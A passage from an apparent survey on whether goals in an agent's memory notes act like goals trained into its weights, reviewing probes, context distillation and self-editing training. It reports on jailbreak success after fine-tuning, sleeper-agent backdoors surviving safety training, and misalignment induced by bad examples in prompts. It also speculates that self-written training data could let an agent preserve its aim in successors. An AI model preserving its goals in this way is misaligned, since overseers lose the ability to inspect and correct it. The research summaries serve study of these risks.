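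Weight updates can also weaken desirable dispositions. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on harmless material such as school mathematics and measured how often jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's refusals, succeeded. The six training methods they compared gave similar results with up to 50,000 tokens of training. From 200,000 tokens on, one of the jailbreaks succeeded increasingly often after ordinary fine-tuning. Methods that limited how far the model could change, or that also trained it against unsafe answers, slowed this increase. The models also agreed more often with statements expressing manipulative or callous traits. Averaged over all amounts of training and all the jailbreaks, however, the methods differed little. On mathematics, attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.1 percent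 after inoculation prompting.

Other trained behavior has proved hard to remove. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when their input contains a trigger. Under some conditions, the behavior survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on attacks meant to expose it. In the Anthropic study, safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained when the model worked as an agent. Later training seems most likely to fail to remove a disposition in situations that the training examples don't cover.

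Retraining a model leaves its notes intact, and the notes can remain useful after the model is replaced. If the maintainer's company switches to a different coding agent, the new agent can read "Keep dependencies few" immediately, and Das and colleagues found that notes often work on models that didn't write them. An adapter fits only the model it was trained for, so the new agent would need a newly trained adapter.

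## Is a goal from the prompt represented like a goal from training?

A coding agent might avoid packages because of a note in its context or because of its training, and someone who saw only the finished code couldn't tell which. The two cases could still differ inside the model. The note might only add a fact about what somebody wants, leaving the model's own assessment of packages as it was after training, or it might change that assessment too. Some researchers have looked for the answer in the model's internal activity, the long list of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

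### Finding a preference vector

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, started from behavior. They collected 6,000 tasks, including ordinary chat requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They showed two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, two tasks at a time and had them choose which one to complete. From these choices they estimated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more reliably the model picks that task over others. The method treats a task's appeal as varying randomly around a mean μ with spread σ, so that

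P(i chosen over j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by exactly the square root in the denominator, the model should pick the better task 84 percent of the time. The researchers used the values that made the observed choices most likely.

They then fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. With x for the activity at the token that ends the user's request, they chose weights w and a constant b so that

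û = w · x + b

came as close as possible to the utility μ. On new tasks, the probe's scores correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 on topics that the researchers had left out of the fitting. As a baseline, they fitted a second probe to the output of a text encoder, a model that turns text into vectors but makes no choices. It did worse, so the first probe was probably reading more than the subject of each task. Gilg and colleagues call w the preference vector.

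### The same tasks under an evil prompt

For the main test, the researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics. They inserted a reply that carried out each request and read the probe at the end of the reply. With no persona prompt, the harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones on Gemma. When the prompt described Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting, the harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher.

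The tasks and the weights were the same both times, so the prompt must have caused the change. Under the evil prompt, the probe gave higher scores to what the evil character favors, even though Gilg and colleagues had fitted it only to the ordinary assistant's choices, without any persona prompt. If the prompt had only added information about a character with different tastes, the assistant's own evaluation could have stayed in place beside that information. This result is the main reason to think that text can alter a model's evaluation as well as its information.

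Wording alone could also change a probe's scores. The text-encoder baseline helps to rule this out, because its difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 without reversing. But when a prompt ordered the model to lie, the encoder's scores for true and false statements reversed, so a probe's reversal is weak evidence without such a comparison. On harmful tasks, the gap also reversed cleanly only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's request, and everywhere in Qwen, it narrowed but did not reverse.

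The vector might also stop measuring preference once the model takes on a persona. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) found that liberal and conservative persona prompts change how a model's internal representations relate to each other. Under these prompts, probes trained without a persona gave politically slanted ratings of truth and morality.

Gilg and colleagues checked for this by testing whether the score still predicts each persona's choices. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's utilities, but +0.24 with the predictions of the assistant's probe. A probe that only reproduced the assistant's preferences would have given a negative correlation. The researchers fitted probes to seven personas, including the assistant, and tested each probe on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe did better than the similarity between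 the two personas' preferences would predict. However, the assistant's probe accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the evil persona's utilities.

Another of their tests is closer to a memory file. They gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence, for example replacing "You are fascinated by TED talks on AI" with a sentence calling such talks dull. They then compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks. The task that matched the edited sentence ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. So one sentence alongside nine unrelated ones was enough to change the score of a particular task. However, that sentence assigns the interest to the model, while a note such as "The maintainer prefers few dependencies" assigns the preference to someone else, and a model might represent that only as a fact about her.

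### Changing choices directly

A score can predict choices without helping to produce them. To test whether the preference vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by adding the vector to its activity at one task's tokens and subtracting it at the other's. They express the steering strength c as a fraction of the activity's average size. As c rose from −0.06 to 0.06, Gemma went from choosing the steered task in about 1 percent of answers to choosing it in about 99 percent. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

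The assistant's vector also controlled the choices of six prompted personas, moving them on average from about 5 to 95 percent. It could even make the evil persona choose a harmless task. If the vector represented obedience to the persona prompt, adding it should have pushed the evil persona toward harm whichever task the researchers steered.

In open-ended conversation, the effect of steering depended on the prompt. With the evil prompt, steering raised a judge's average rating of how evil the replies were from 3.14 to 4.9. Without that prompt, the rating stayed near the minimum of 1. So the vector seems to represent something like "favored", and the prompt influences what the model favors.

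The steering results warrant caution. The researchers chose the limit of 0.06 after seeing the results. On Qwen, steering of similar strength moved choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma. Much stronger steering moved Qwen's choices by no more than 17 points, though the researchers tried it on only ten pairs of tasks. When they removed the preference vector from Gemma's activity, 98 to 99 percent of its choices stayed the same, more than when they removed a random vector. Gemma evidently has other ways of making these choices, so the vector can influence its preferences but is not the only place they are stored.

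### When the persona is in the weights

To compare prompting with training, Gilg and colleagues took eleven characters that Maiya and colleagues had trained into Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a probe to the original Llama and applied it to each trained version. For all eleven, the probe predicted the character's preferences better than the original model's preferences did. The misaligned character's utilities correlated at −0.14 with the original model's utilities and at 0.25 with the probe's predictions, almost the same as the figures for the evil prompt on Gemma. They used the best of five layers for each character, which somewhat favors the probe.

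In an appendix, Gilg and colleagues report a very different result for Qwen-3.5-122B, which they fine-tuned on 1,485 examples to make it a sadist. The fine-tuned model chose the harmful task in 78 percent of pairs. The ordinary assistant's probe gave predictions that had a correlation of only −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and a probe fitted to the sadist had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's. Typical correlations between prompted personas were 0.4 to 0.7. They suggest that fine-tuning gave the model preferences with a structure at least partly separate from the assistant's.

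That contrast is weaker than it looks, because the range of 0.4 to 0.7 comes from Gemma, where the assistant's probe also reached only 0.24 for the evil persona. The researchers measured the sadist's utilities and activity with a sadistic persona prompt in place, so the test did not isolate the weights. They also don't report the correlation between the sadist's utilities and the assistant's. If the two sets of utilities are strongly opposed, even −0.10 could be higher than that correlation.

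The Llama and Qwen results also differ in model size, design, character and training method, any of which could explain the gap. A fairer test would give the same model the same character, once by prompting and once by training. *Personality Vector* (2025) comes close to this with Llama-3.1-8B. On a personality questionnaire, the activations of a model prompted with a personality and a model fine-tuned on one had a cosine similarity above 0.90 at every layer, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The fine-tuned model's similarity to the original, unprompted model fell steadily in later layers. This is some evidence that prompting and training lead to similar internal states. But the measure covers everything the models compute while answering the same questions, not just their representation of personality.

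### Context as a temporary weight change

There is also a mathematical argument that the difference between text and training is smaller than it seems. It began with learning from examples in the context. Suppose the context contains pairs (x_1, y_1) to (x_N, y_N), and the model has to predict the y that goes with a new x. A programmer could instead train a small linear model on the pairs, with weights W and squared error as the loss. One training step changes the weights by

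ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (W x_i − y_i) x_iᵀ.

If W starts at zero, the trained model's prediction for the new x is

ΔW x = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i · x).

A simplified attention layer, one without softmax, can compute the same sum. It compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up the earlier answers, weighted by how well the inputs match. The layer makes the prediction that a training step would have produced, without changing its weights. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out this construction and found that layers trained on such problems came to match it. They expect it to explain only a limited part of how language models learn from context.

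Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derived a more general identity that doesn't require examples or simplified attention. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, an attention layer gathers information from other tokens and passes a vector to a feedforward layer, which first multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Let a be the vector for some token without a note in the context, and a + δ the vector with the note. The question is which change to W would have the same effect as the note:

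(W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ), and therefore ΔW a = Wδ.

One solution is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / (a · a),

because multiplying it by a gives Wδ(a · a)/(a · a) = Wδ. This ΔW is a column of numbers times a row, which makes it a matrix of rank one, like the smallest possible low-rank adapter. Dherin and colleagues prove that no smaller change, measured by the sum of its squared entries, has the same effect. It also leaves the layer's response to any vector perpendicular to a as it was.

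In a small example, W has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). Its first output is the score for installing a package, and its second is the score for writing the code by hand. Without a note, a = (1, 1) and the scores are 4 and 3, so the agent installs the package. The note "Keep dependencies few" shifts a by δ = (−1, 1) to (0, 2). The scores become 2 and 4, so the agent writes the code itself. Here Wδ = (−2, 1) and a · a = 2, so ΔW has the rows (−1, −1) and (0.5, 0.5). The changed matrix, W + ΔW, has the rows (2, 0) and (1.5, 2.5). It also gives scores of 2 and 4 when multiplied by the original vector (1, 1), with no note in the context.

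But the match holds only for that token. Suppose the vector for the next token is (1, 0) and the note doesn't affect it. The correct outputs are 3 and 1, but the changed matrix gives 2 and 1.5. Each token needs its own ΔW, whereas fine-tuning applies one change to all of them. The model never stores these changes either. Once the harness removes the note, δ and ΔW are both zero, and the next session starts from W.

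Dherin and colleagues confirmed the identity to about six decimal places in a ten-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems. Layers with the usual shortcut connections need a change to a vector of constants as well as to W. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the identity to all token positions and to later layers, and also tests it on simple regression. Dherin and colleagues also fitted a single fixed ΔW that approximates the changes for many inputs at once, but only in a one-layer model.

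The identity holds for any text, even nonsense, and even for untrained weights. A phone number and a goal both produce changes of the same form, so we can't tell from the mathematics whether a note gave the model information or a motive. But the identity does answer the argument that text could never motivate a model because it leaves the weights unchanged. For any given token, a note can have exactly the same effect as some change to the weights.

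### Bad examples in the prompt

If context can act like training, a few bad examples in a prompt might affect a model's behavior on unrelated questions, as they do in emergent misalignment after fine-tuning. Afonin and colleagues reported this effect in 2025. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues examined when it occurs. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about either investing or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions that were mostly about other things. When the advice appeared as documents to consult, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 1 percent. The rate was about 30 percentage points higher when the same advice appeared as examples of an assistant's replies. For instance, the model that had seen the examples responded to a question about loneliness after moving abroad by recommending that the user cut off their social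 support.

Bad advice in the prompt apparently leads to misaligned answers on other topics only if the model treats the advice as behavior to continue. When Liu and colleagues presented bad investment advice as documents but asked Gemini to continue in the same style, misaligned answers rose from 0 to 68 percent. The same request had no such effect with safe advice. Models usually receive a memory file as text to consult, which should make misaligned answers less likely, but a note with instructions for the next instance to carry on as before could serve as the request to continue. When a system message marked the advice as untrusted evidence, misaligned answers fell from 40 to 56 percent to none in 105 attempts per condition.

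The effect also depends on the model. Grok 4.1 showed it when the bad advice was in an assistant's earlier turns, but hardly at all when the advice came from a tool. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 did not show the effect.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared prompts with fine-tuning on the same four open-weight models. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on insecure code, and gave the original either an evil system prompt or eight examples of evil answers. A judge model rated how evil the replies to ordinary chat prompts were, from 0 to 100. They also measured how far each prompt was from the insecure-code data in the original model's internal activity, and correlated this distance with the ratings.

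| Method | Average evil rating | Correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Evil system prompt | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil examples in context | 17.5 | 0.43 |

Compared with fine-tuning, the examples had a little under two-thirds of the effect, and the system prompt had nearly twice the effect. However, the examples were openly evil answers to general questions, so the model didn't have to generalize from a narrow topic. Liu and colleagues used narrow examples, but they had no fine-tuned version of Gemini for comparison. The relative size of the two effects is therefore still unknown for narrow examples.

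Li and colleagues conclude from the correlations that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a prompted persona. After fine-tuning, the models behaved worst on prompts that resembled the training data, but the other two methods did not produce this pattern. However, the prompted models had never seen the insecure code, so there was little reason to expect their behavior to depend on distance from it. Measuring distance from the examples in the prompt would have been a fairer test. The average for the evil prompt also combines very different correlations, from −0.66 for Olmo to 0.69 for Gemma.

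Their evidence that trained misalignment takes more than one form is stronger. They extracted the direction in Olmo's internal activity associated with misaligned answers after different kinds of training. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 percent. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) likewise found that such directions in Qwen2.5 share a component but do not all lie along one axis. If two kinds of training can lead to such different representations, a difference between a prompt and one fine-tuned model is weak evidence about text and training in general.

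### Shared evaluation and derived motivation

Suppose later experiments found that the note "Keep dependencies few" lowers the preference score for installing a package in the same way that training would. The note would then affect how the model ranks its options, not only what it believes. In that respect, it would act more like a desire than a fact.

The motivation could still be derived from an older disposition. Training may have given Gemma a disposition to play whatever character a prompt describes, and under the evil prompt that disposition would raise the scores of harmful tasks. Similarly, a courier given a new address looks more favorably on the streets that lead there, although he only wants to be paid. The changed scores show that the prompt affects how Gemma evaluates tasks, but the prompt may only be directing the older disposition.

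A probe could help separate these explanations. An experimenter could again tell the agent that nobody had wanted the note, and measure the preference score for installing a package before and after. If the score returned to its level without the note, the evaluation had depended on the note's apparent authority. If the agent began installing packages but the score stayed low, reading the note might have left a preference that the agent was overriding, which could not be detected from behavior alone. The experimenter would first have to check that the probe still predicted choices after the correction, because a change of context can greatly alter what a probe measures.

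Even if a model represented a goal from a note exactly as it represents a goal from training, the note's effect would not last. The preference would disappear when the note left the context and return only when a harness loaded the note again, while a trained preference would be available in every session. Different representations would not prove that notes can't motivate a model, because dispositional accounts define a desire by what it leads someone to do, and a preference from a note could meet that standard.

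## What happens to a goal when notes are trained into the weights?

Suppose the note "Keep dependencies few" has been in the agent's memory file for a year, and the maintainer now wants the same behavior without the note. She could use context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a text as it behaves when the text is in its context. This is the most direct way to move a note's effects into the weights, but it also removes the sentence where people could read what the agent was aiming at.

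### Matching a copy that has the note

The method uses two copies of a model. The teacher has the text c in its context, and the student doesn't. Both receive the same request x, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities q closer to the teacher's probabilities p. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them,

KL(p(y | c, x) ‖ q(y | x)) = Σ p(y | c, x) ln [p(y | c, x) / q(y | x)],

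where the sum runs over the possible outputs y. The loss is zero if the two copies agree exactly. Training minimizes its average over many requests, as *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) writes it.

Suppose that, on a typical request, the teacher avoids adding a new dependency with probability 0.9 and the student does so with probability 0.5. Treating these as the only two outcomes, the loss is

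0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. When the student reaches 0.8, the loss is down to 0.04, and at 0.9 it is zero. The student then avoids packages as often as the teacher, although its context contains no sentence about dependencies.

Fine-tuning on the note "Keep dependencies few" would mainly make a model more likely to write that sentence, whereas distillation trains the model to behave as it would with the note in its context. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which introduced context distillation, explains why fine-tuning on a text differs from putting it in the context, using a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on the list doesn't predict 64 at the start of a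 new text, though it has learned something about counting.

### From an assistant prompt to a model's own lessons

Askell and colleagues distilled a prompt of fourteen sample conversations into a model's weights so that it would act as a polite, helpful and accurate assistant without the prompt. In their larger models, distilling the prompt reduced toxic output about as much as loading it did. People who compared the two versions preferred the prompted one about 53 percent of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost some of the effect. The researchers also suggested distilling repeatedly, which they compared to giving the model a "long-term memory or pseudo-identity".

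*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) generalized the method. The teacher can have instructions, examples or room to reason step by step, while the student learns to give only the final answer. Across ten language tasks, the average score of a student without instructions rose from 9.0 to 34.7 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. Snell and colleagues compare this training to typing a friend's phone number until it becomes a habit. Such a habit can also outlast its usefulness, as when people dial a friend's old number after it has changed.

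In these early versions, the student trains on text it didn't write, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which the teacher may never make. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the student write a response without the notes. A teacher that has the notes then supplies its probabilities at each token of that response. The paper also reverses the divergence to KL(q ‖ p), which is 0.51 nats in the maintainer's example. This order mainly penalizes the student for outputs the teacher would rarely produce, while the original order mainly penalizes it for giving too little probability to outputs the teacher favors.

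Ye and colleagues distilled lessons that the models had written themselves. After each mathematics problem, Qwen3-8B wrote down what it had learned, without being told the correct answer. The instructions asked for broadly applicable insights, not details of the problem. Accuracy on new problems rose from 75.0 to 77.6 percent with the lessons in context, and to 79.7 percent after distillation, without the lessons in context. The distilled model could outperform the prompted one because distillation also gave it practice on additional problems. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a smaller model won 9.4 percent of games at first, 48.4 percent with lessons in context and 53.9 percent after distillation.

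In self-distillation, one model serves as both teacher and student. If the teacher's weights change along with the student's, the student's target changes during training. In Sokoban, the win rate was 18.8 percent when the teacher changed and 53.9 percent when it was frozen.

The best method for a single round of training may not be the best for repeated rounds. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026) reports that performance can get worse when a model learns from its own experience over several rounds. It reports lasting improvement from training on successful attempts by a model that had the lessons in context, which is closer to the older method.

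### A nightly pipeline for one user

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, propose consolidating each user's conversations into weights overnight. Their pipeline has three stages:

1. Reflection: Claude Sonnet 4 reads the conversations three times and extracts corrections, project facts and the user's preferences.
2. Synthesis: the same model writes 20 short conversations about each extracted item, with varied wording and kinds of question.
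3. Training: the pipeline fits a low-rank adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to these conversations.

The training stage uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss instead of KL divergence, but the idea is similar. One model writes with the extracted item in its context, and another learns to respond without it. For one simulated project, training took about 1.5 hours on a data-center graphics card and 8.2 hours on a consumer one.

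The researchers compared this with compaction, in which a harness replaces a long conversation with a summary about one-sixth as long. They simulated ten software projects, each with three rounds of compaction and new work, and asked 1,146 questions about the original conversations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Condition | User preferences | Corrections | Project facts | All questions |
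|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 31.8 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| After three compactions | 62.0 | 36.3 | 31.5 | 36.8 |
| Trained adapter, no record | 94.3 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| Original conversation in context | 91.1 | 93.0 | 89.3 | 90.1 |

The model retained preferences best, which is encouraging for passing on goals. But the questions tested only whether the model could state the right information. A model can correctly report that the user wants tests run before a change is finished and still not run them.

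The comparison also omits the most obvious alternative, a memory file or retrieval store containing the same extracted items. The results therefore show that weights retained more information than repeated summaries did, but not that weights retain more than good notes. Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote the simulated conversations, chose the test questions and judged the answers, so the test may favor the kind of item this model tends to extract.

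### SEAL and self-written training data

Dennis and colleagues fixed the form of the training conversations in advance. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which the model instead learns to write its own training data. The model reads a passage and produces a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. An inner loop fine-tunes an adapter on the self-edit, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer loop then trains the model to produce more self-edits like those that led to the best answers.

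Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the passage alone raised its accuracy only slightly, from 32.7 to 33.5 percent. Adding implications the model wrote itself raised accuracy to 39.7 percent. After two rounds of the outer loop, accuracy reached 47.0 percent, slightly more than the 46.3 percent with implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1. When the researchers applied many self-edits one after another, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined.

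SEAL gives an instance some control over the weights of its successors. The reward depends only on the answers to the experimenters' questions, so the model learns to write material that teaches the passage well. But a self-edit that also included examples of an agent avoiding packages would get the same reward if the answers stayed as good, and the inner loop would train on those examples too. This would give an agent trying to preserve an aim, as in the fifth earlier test, an unusually direct way to do it.

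The published results concern factual recall and visual puzzles, and none shows a goal being trained into the weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including changes to the software around the model. But both it and SEAL restrict self-edits to training data and training settings.

### Cartridges: training without changing the weights

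A text can also be distilled into something the harness can load and unload. When a model reads a text, its attention layers store a key vector and a value vector for each token, which the model uses to compute later tokens. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) replaces the stored vectors for a long document with a much smaller set of trained ones, called a cartridge. The loss is again the KL divergence from a teacher that has the text in context, but training changes only the vectors in the cartridge. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) also keeps the model's weights frozen.

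Across several tests with documents of 100,000 tokens or more, cartridges matched the quality of having the document in context while using 38.6 times less memory. They also reduced accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions less than low-rank adapters did. Accuracy fell from 54.7 to 45.3 percent as the researchers made the adapters larger, but only to 54.3 percent with cartridges of similar size.

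If a cartridge held the maintainer's preference, she could remove it by unloading a file, as with a note, and the model would be exactly as it was before. But she couldn't open the file to check its contents or correct a word. The researchers tested documents such as medical records and financial filings, so we are inferring that a standing instruction would work equally well. The loss gives some reason to expect this, since it is calculated the same way whether the text states a fact or gives an order.

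### One loss, two kinds of student

Suppose distillation succeeds and the student avoids packages in 90 percent of ordinary requests. It may have learned that the maintainer wants few dependencies. If so, its motivation still derives from helpfulness, and the only change is that this information is now stored in the weights instead of the note. Or it may have acquired a tendency to avoid packages regardless of what anyone wants. Either student would match the teacher's probabilities on the training requests, so both would have a loss of zero.

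As with a note, telling the agent that the maintainer no longer minds packages could distinguish the two. Which one training produces depends on the examples and on what the model learns easily. The experiments on mathematics, games and factual questions were not designed to test this.

### Conditions and exceptions

Many instructions apply only sometimes, and an experiment by Snell and colleagues shows how such a condition can get lost. They trained a student to perform one of four classification tasks according to a number in its prompt, while the teacher had the full instructions for that task. They then shuffled the numbers among the tasks and distilled again to see whether the new assignments would replace the old ones.

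At first, each instruction's training inputs came only from its own task. The student got 68 percent right with the correct instruction number and 61 percent with a wrong one, so it was mostly ignoring the number and choosing the task that suited the input. When training paired every instruction with inputs from all four tasks, accuracy was 70 percent with the correct number and 16 percent with a wrong one. The student now used the number to choose the task, because the training data included cases in which the number made a difference.

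The same reasoning applies to "Keep dependencies few, unless I ask for a package." Suppose the teacher avoids packages with probability 0.9 on ordinary requests, but with probability 0.1 when the maintainer asks for one. A student that avoids packages with probability 0.9 every time has a loss of zero on ordinary requests and

0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76 nats

on the exceptions. If none of the training requests asks for a package, the student's average loss is zero and training does nothing to correct it. If one in a hundred does, the average loss is about 0.018 nats, a twentieth of the 0.37 nats at which training began. The exception may survive anyway, because the original model already installs packages on request and training could leave that behavior alone.

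One of the preferences that Dennis and colleagues extracted has an exception of this kind. The user wants the model to change only what she asks for, and to mention other problems but not fix them unless she agrees. In the published example, the model fixes one line and mentions a second problem without fixing it. Each synthesized conversation has one user message and one reply, so none can show the model raising a problem, the user agreeing and the model then fixing it. A model trained this way could learn to leave other problems alone without learning to fix them once the user agrees, though the researchers didn't test for that.

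A note can also be too broad before distillation. Liang and colleagues found that agents often turn a single request into a general rule, and distillation would train that rule into the weights.

### Reporting the source

An instance with a note in its context can quote the note and identify the memory file as its source. After the note is distilled into the weights, the model can describe the source only if it was trained to. The conversations that Dennis and colleagues synthesized include recall questions, which helps explain why their model can state so many preferences. They didn't test whether the model can report when or why the user expressed a preference.

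Training could teach a model to cite notes it doesn't have. In their mathematics experiments, Ye and colleagues prompted the teacher to explain which of its recorded lessons it was using. A student that imitates the teacher closely might refer to those lessons when none are in its context. The researchers report only accuracy, so this too is an inference.

If the maintainer asks a distilled agent why it avoids packages, its answer comes from the same weights that produce the habit. The answer may be correct, but the agent has no record to check it against, so the maintainer can check it only if she kept the original note.

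### Bringing the text back or setting it aside

Once a text has been distilled into a model's weights, putting it back in the prompt can lower the model's accuracy. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 14 combinations of model and task, and accuracy clearly fell in eight of them. Before distillation, a system prompt raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on medical questions from 60.0 to 73.2 percent. After distillation, the model scored 74.8 percent without the prompt and 65.3 percent with it. In a few other combinations the text still helped, apparently because the distilled model had not fully absorbed it. Each result comes from a single training run.

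The researchers also report "harm", the share of successes without the text that became failures with it. The highest figure, 41.2 percent, comes from a navigation game in which the win rate fell from 63.8 to 52.6 percent. The model's moves were partly random and it played each game once per condition, so harm would have been about 47 percent even if the results with and without the text had been unrelated. The fall in the win rate is therefore more useful. The medical test had no such randomness, and restoring the prompt there turned 15.7 percent of the correct answers into wrong ones.

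Distillation trains the student's output only when the text is absent, so its output when the text is present can drift. In the maintainer's case, the effects of the training and the returning note might combine. Training that raises the probability of avoiding a package from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the odds from 1:1 to 9:1. If the returning note multiplied the odds by nine again, they would be 81:1, and the agent would avoid packages 98.8 percent of the time, more often than the teacher did. This calculation is only an illustration, because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, not the strength of a preference.

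The remedy adds a second loss that keeps the student's output with the text close to its output without it. For Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy with the medical prompt rose to 75.3 percent and harm fell to 1.6 percent. By design, the text then has little effect. The experiments put only the original wording back in the prompt, so they don't show whether such training also makes a model less responsive to an edited version. This matters because the maintainer might later want to correct her instruction.

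The evidence on contrary instructions is indirect. Maiya and colleagues trained characters into models, starting with a prompted teacher, and these were on average harder to set aside than prompted characters. However, a later stage of training contributed to that. In Snell and colleagues' work, a second round of distillation replaced the earlier assignments. A distilled instruction can therefore be reversed, but this takes another training run, or unloading the adapter if there is one, whereas a note only needs to be edited.

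### Combining notes and weights

In the position paper *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue, without experiments, that agents need both retrieved notes and weight updates. They propose a core model with a working memory for the current task and a long-term memory for facts, events and personal experience. New information goes into long-term memory, where the system can retrieve it immediately. The system trains some of it into the core model only occasionally, after much experience has accumulated.

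Dorovatas and colleagues reject two simpler designs. One relies on ever longer contexts, which takes a lot of compute, and models reason less well as their contexts grow. The other updates the weights continually, which makes a model forget earlier learning. They also point out that removing one memory from shared weights may damage others, unlike deleting an entry from a store of separate records.

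For goals, this comparison favors keeping preferences in long-term memory and training only general skills into the weights. The proposal gives some support to this split, since it lists personalization among the benefits of explicit memory and notes that a user's needs change over time. The maintainer could still edit her note "Keep dependencies few," and skill at writing small parsers could be trained into the weights.

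But this division may not hold in practice. An agent that follows her note for months will accumulate examples of code without packages, and training on those examples to build coding skill would also train in the preference. Dorovatas and colleagues suggest that once the core model has absorbed an experience, the system could compress or eventually delete the record. If it deleted her original remark, the preference would still be in the weights, but nobody could look up what she had asked for or which exceptions she had allowed.

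## Can layers that learn during use carry a goal between sessions?

Context distillation and nightly consolidation both need someone to collect records and run a training job. Some experimental models instead have fast weights, which train a little on everything the model reads. If the maintainer tells such a model on Monday that she wants few dependencies, her remark changes some of its weights during that session, without a training job or memory file. Tuesday's instance inherits the change only if the harness keeps the fast weights when Monday's session ends.

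### Storing two requests in one matrix

The simplest memory of this kind is a matrix W that stores pairs of vectors. In each pair, the key k represents what a piece of text is about, and the value v represents what to recall about it. To recall something, the layer multiplies W by a key. To store a pair, it takes one training step on the loss

½‖Wk − v‖²,

which is zero if the key already brings back the right value. The gradient of this loss is (Wk − v)kᵀ, so the step is

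W ← W − η(Wk − v)kᵀ.

This is the delta rule. The part in parentheses is the error in what the memory currently recalls, so storing a pair that W already holds changes nothing. The simpler Hebbian rule adds ηvkᵀ without an error term, so storing the same pair twice doubles what the key retrieves.

Suppose the maintainer says that date code should be written by hand and, later in the same session, that a package is fine for reading configuration files. In each value, the first number stands for writing the code by hand and the second for installing a package. Date requests have the key (1, 0) and the value (1, 0). If W starts at zero and η is 1, the first update gives W the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the date key then retrieves exactly (1, 0).

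Configuration requests somewhat resemble date requests, so their key is (0.6, 0.8). Before the maintainer says anything about configuration, this key returns (0.6, 0), so her first remark already affects a case it didn't mention. Her second remark supplies the value (0, 1). The error is (0.6, −1), and the update gives W the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (0.6, 0.8). The configuration key now returns the correct value, (0, 1). But the date key returns (0.64, 0.6), so the memory now favors handwritten date code only slightly.

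Researchers call this interference. The damage to the first pair equals the error in the second multiplied by the dot product of the two keys (0.6 here). If the configuration key had been (0, 1), the dot product would have been zero and W would have held both pairs perfectly, but the first remark would not have carried over to the configuration key at all. In this kind of memory, the similarity that lets a preference apply to new cases also lets later text overwrite it.

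### Test-time training layers

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, turned this idea into a layer for language models. An attention layer keeps a record of every token in the context, so each new token takes more work as the text grows. A recurrent layer compresses the text into a state of fixed size, which keeps the work per token constant but loses detail. In a test-time training (TTT) layer, that state is itself a small model f with weights W, either a single matrix or a two-layer network. For each token x_t, the layer takes the step

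W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t), with ℓ = ‖f(θ_K x_t; W) − θ_V x_t‖²,

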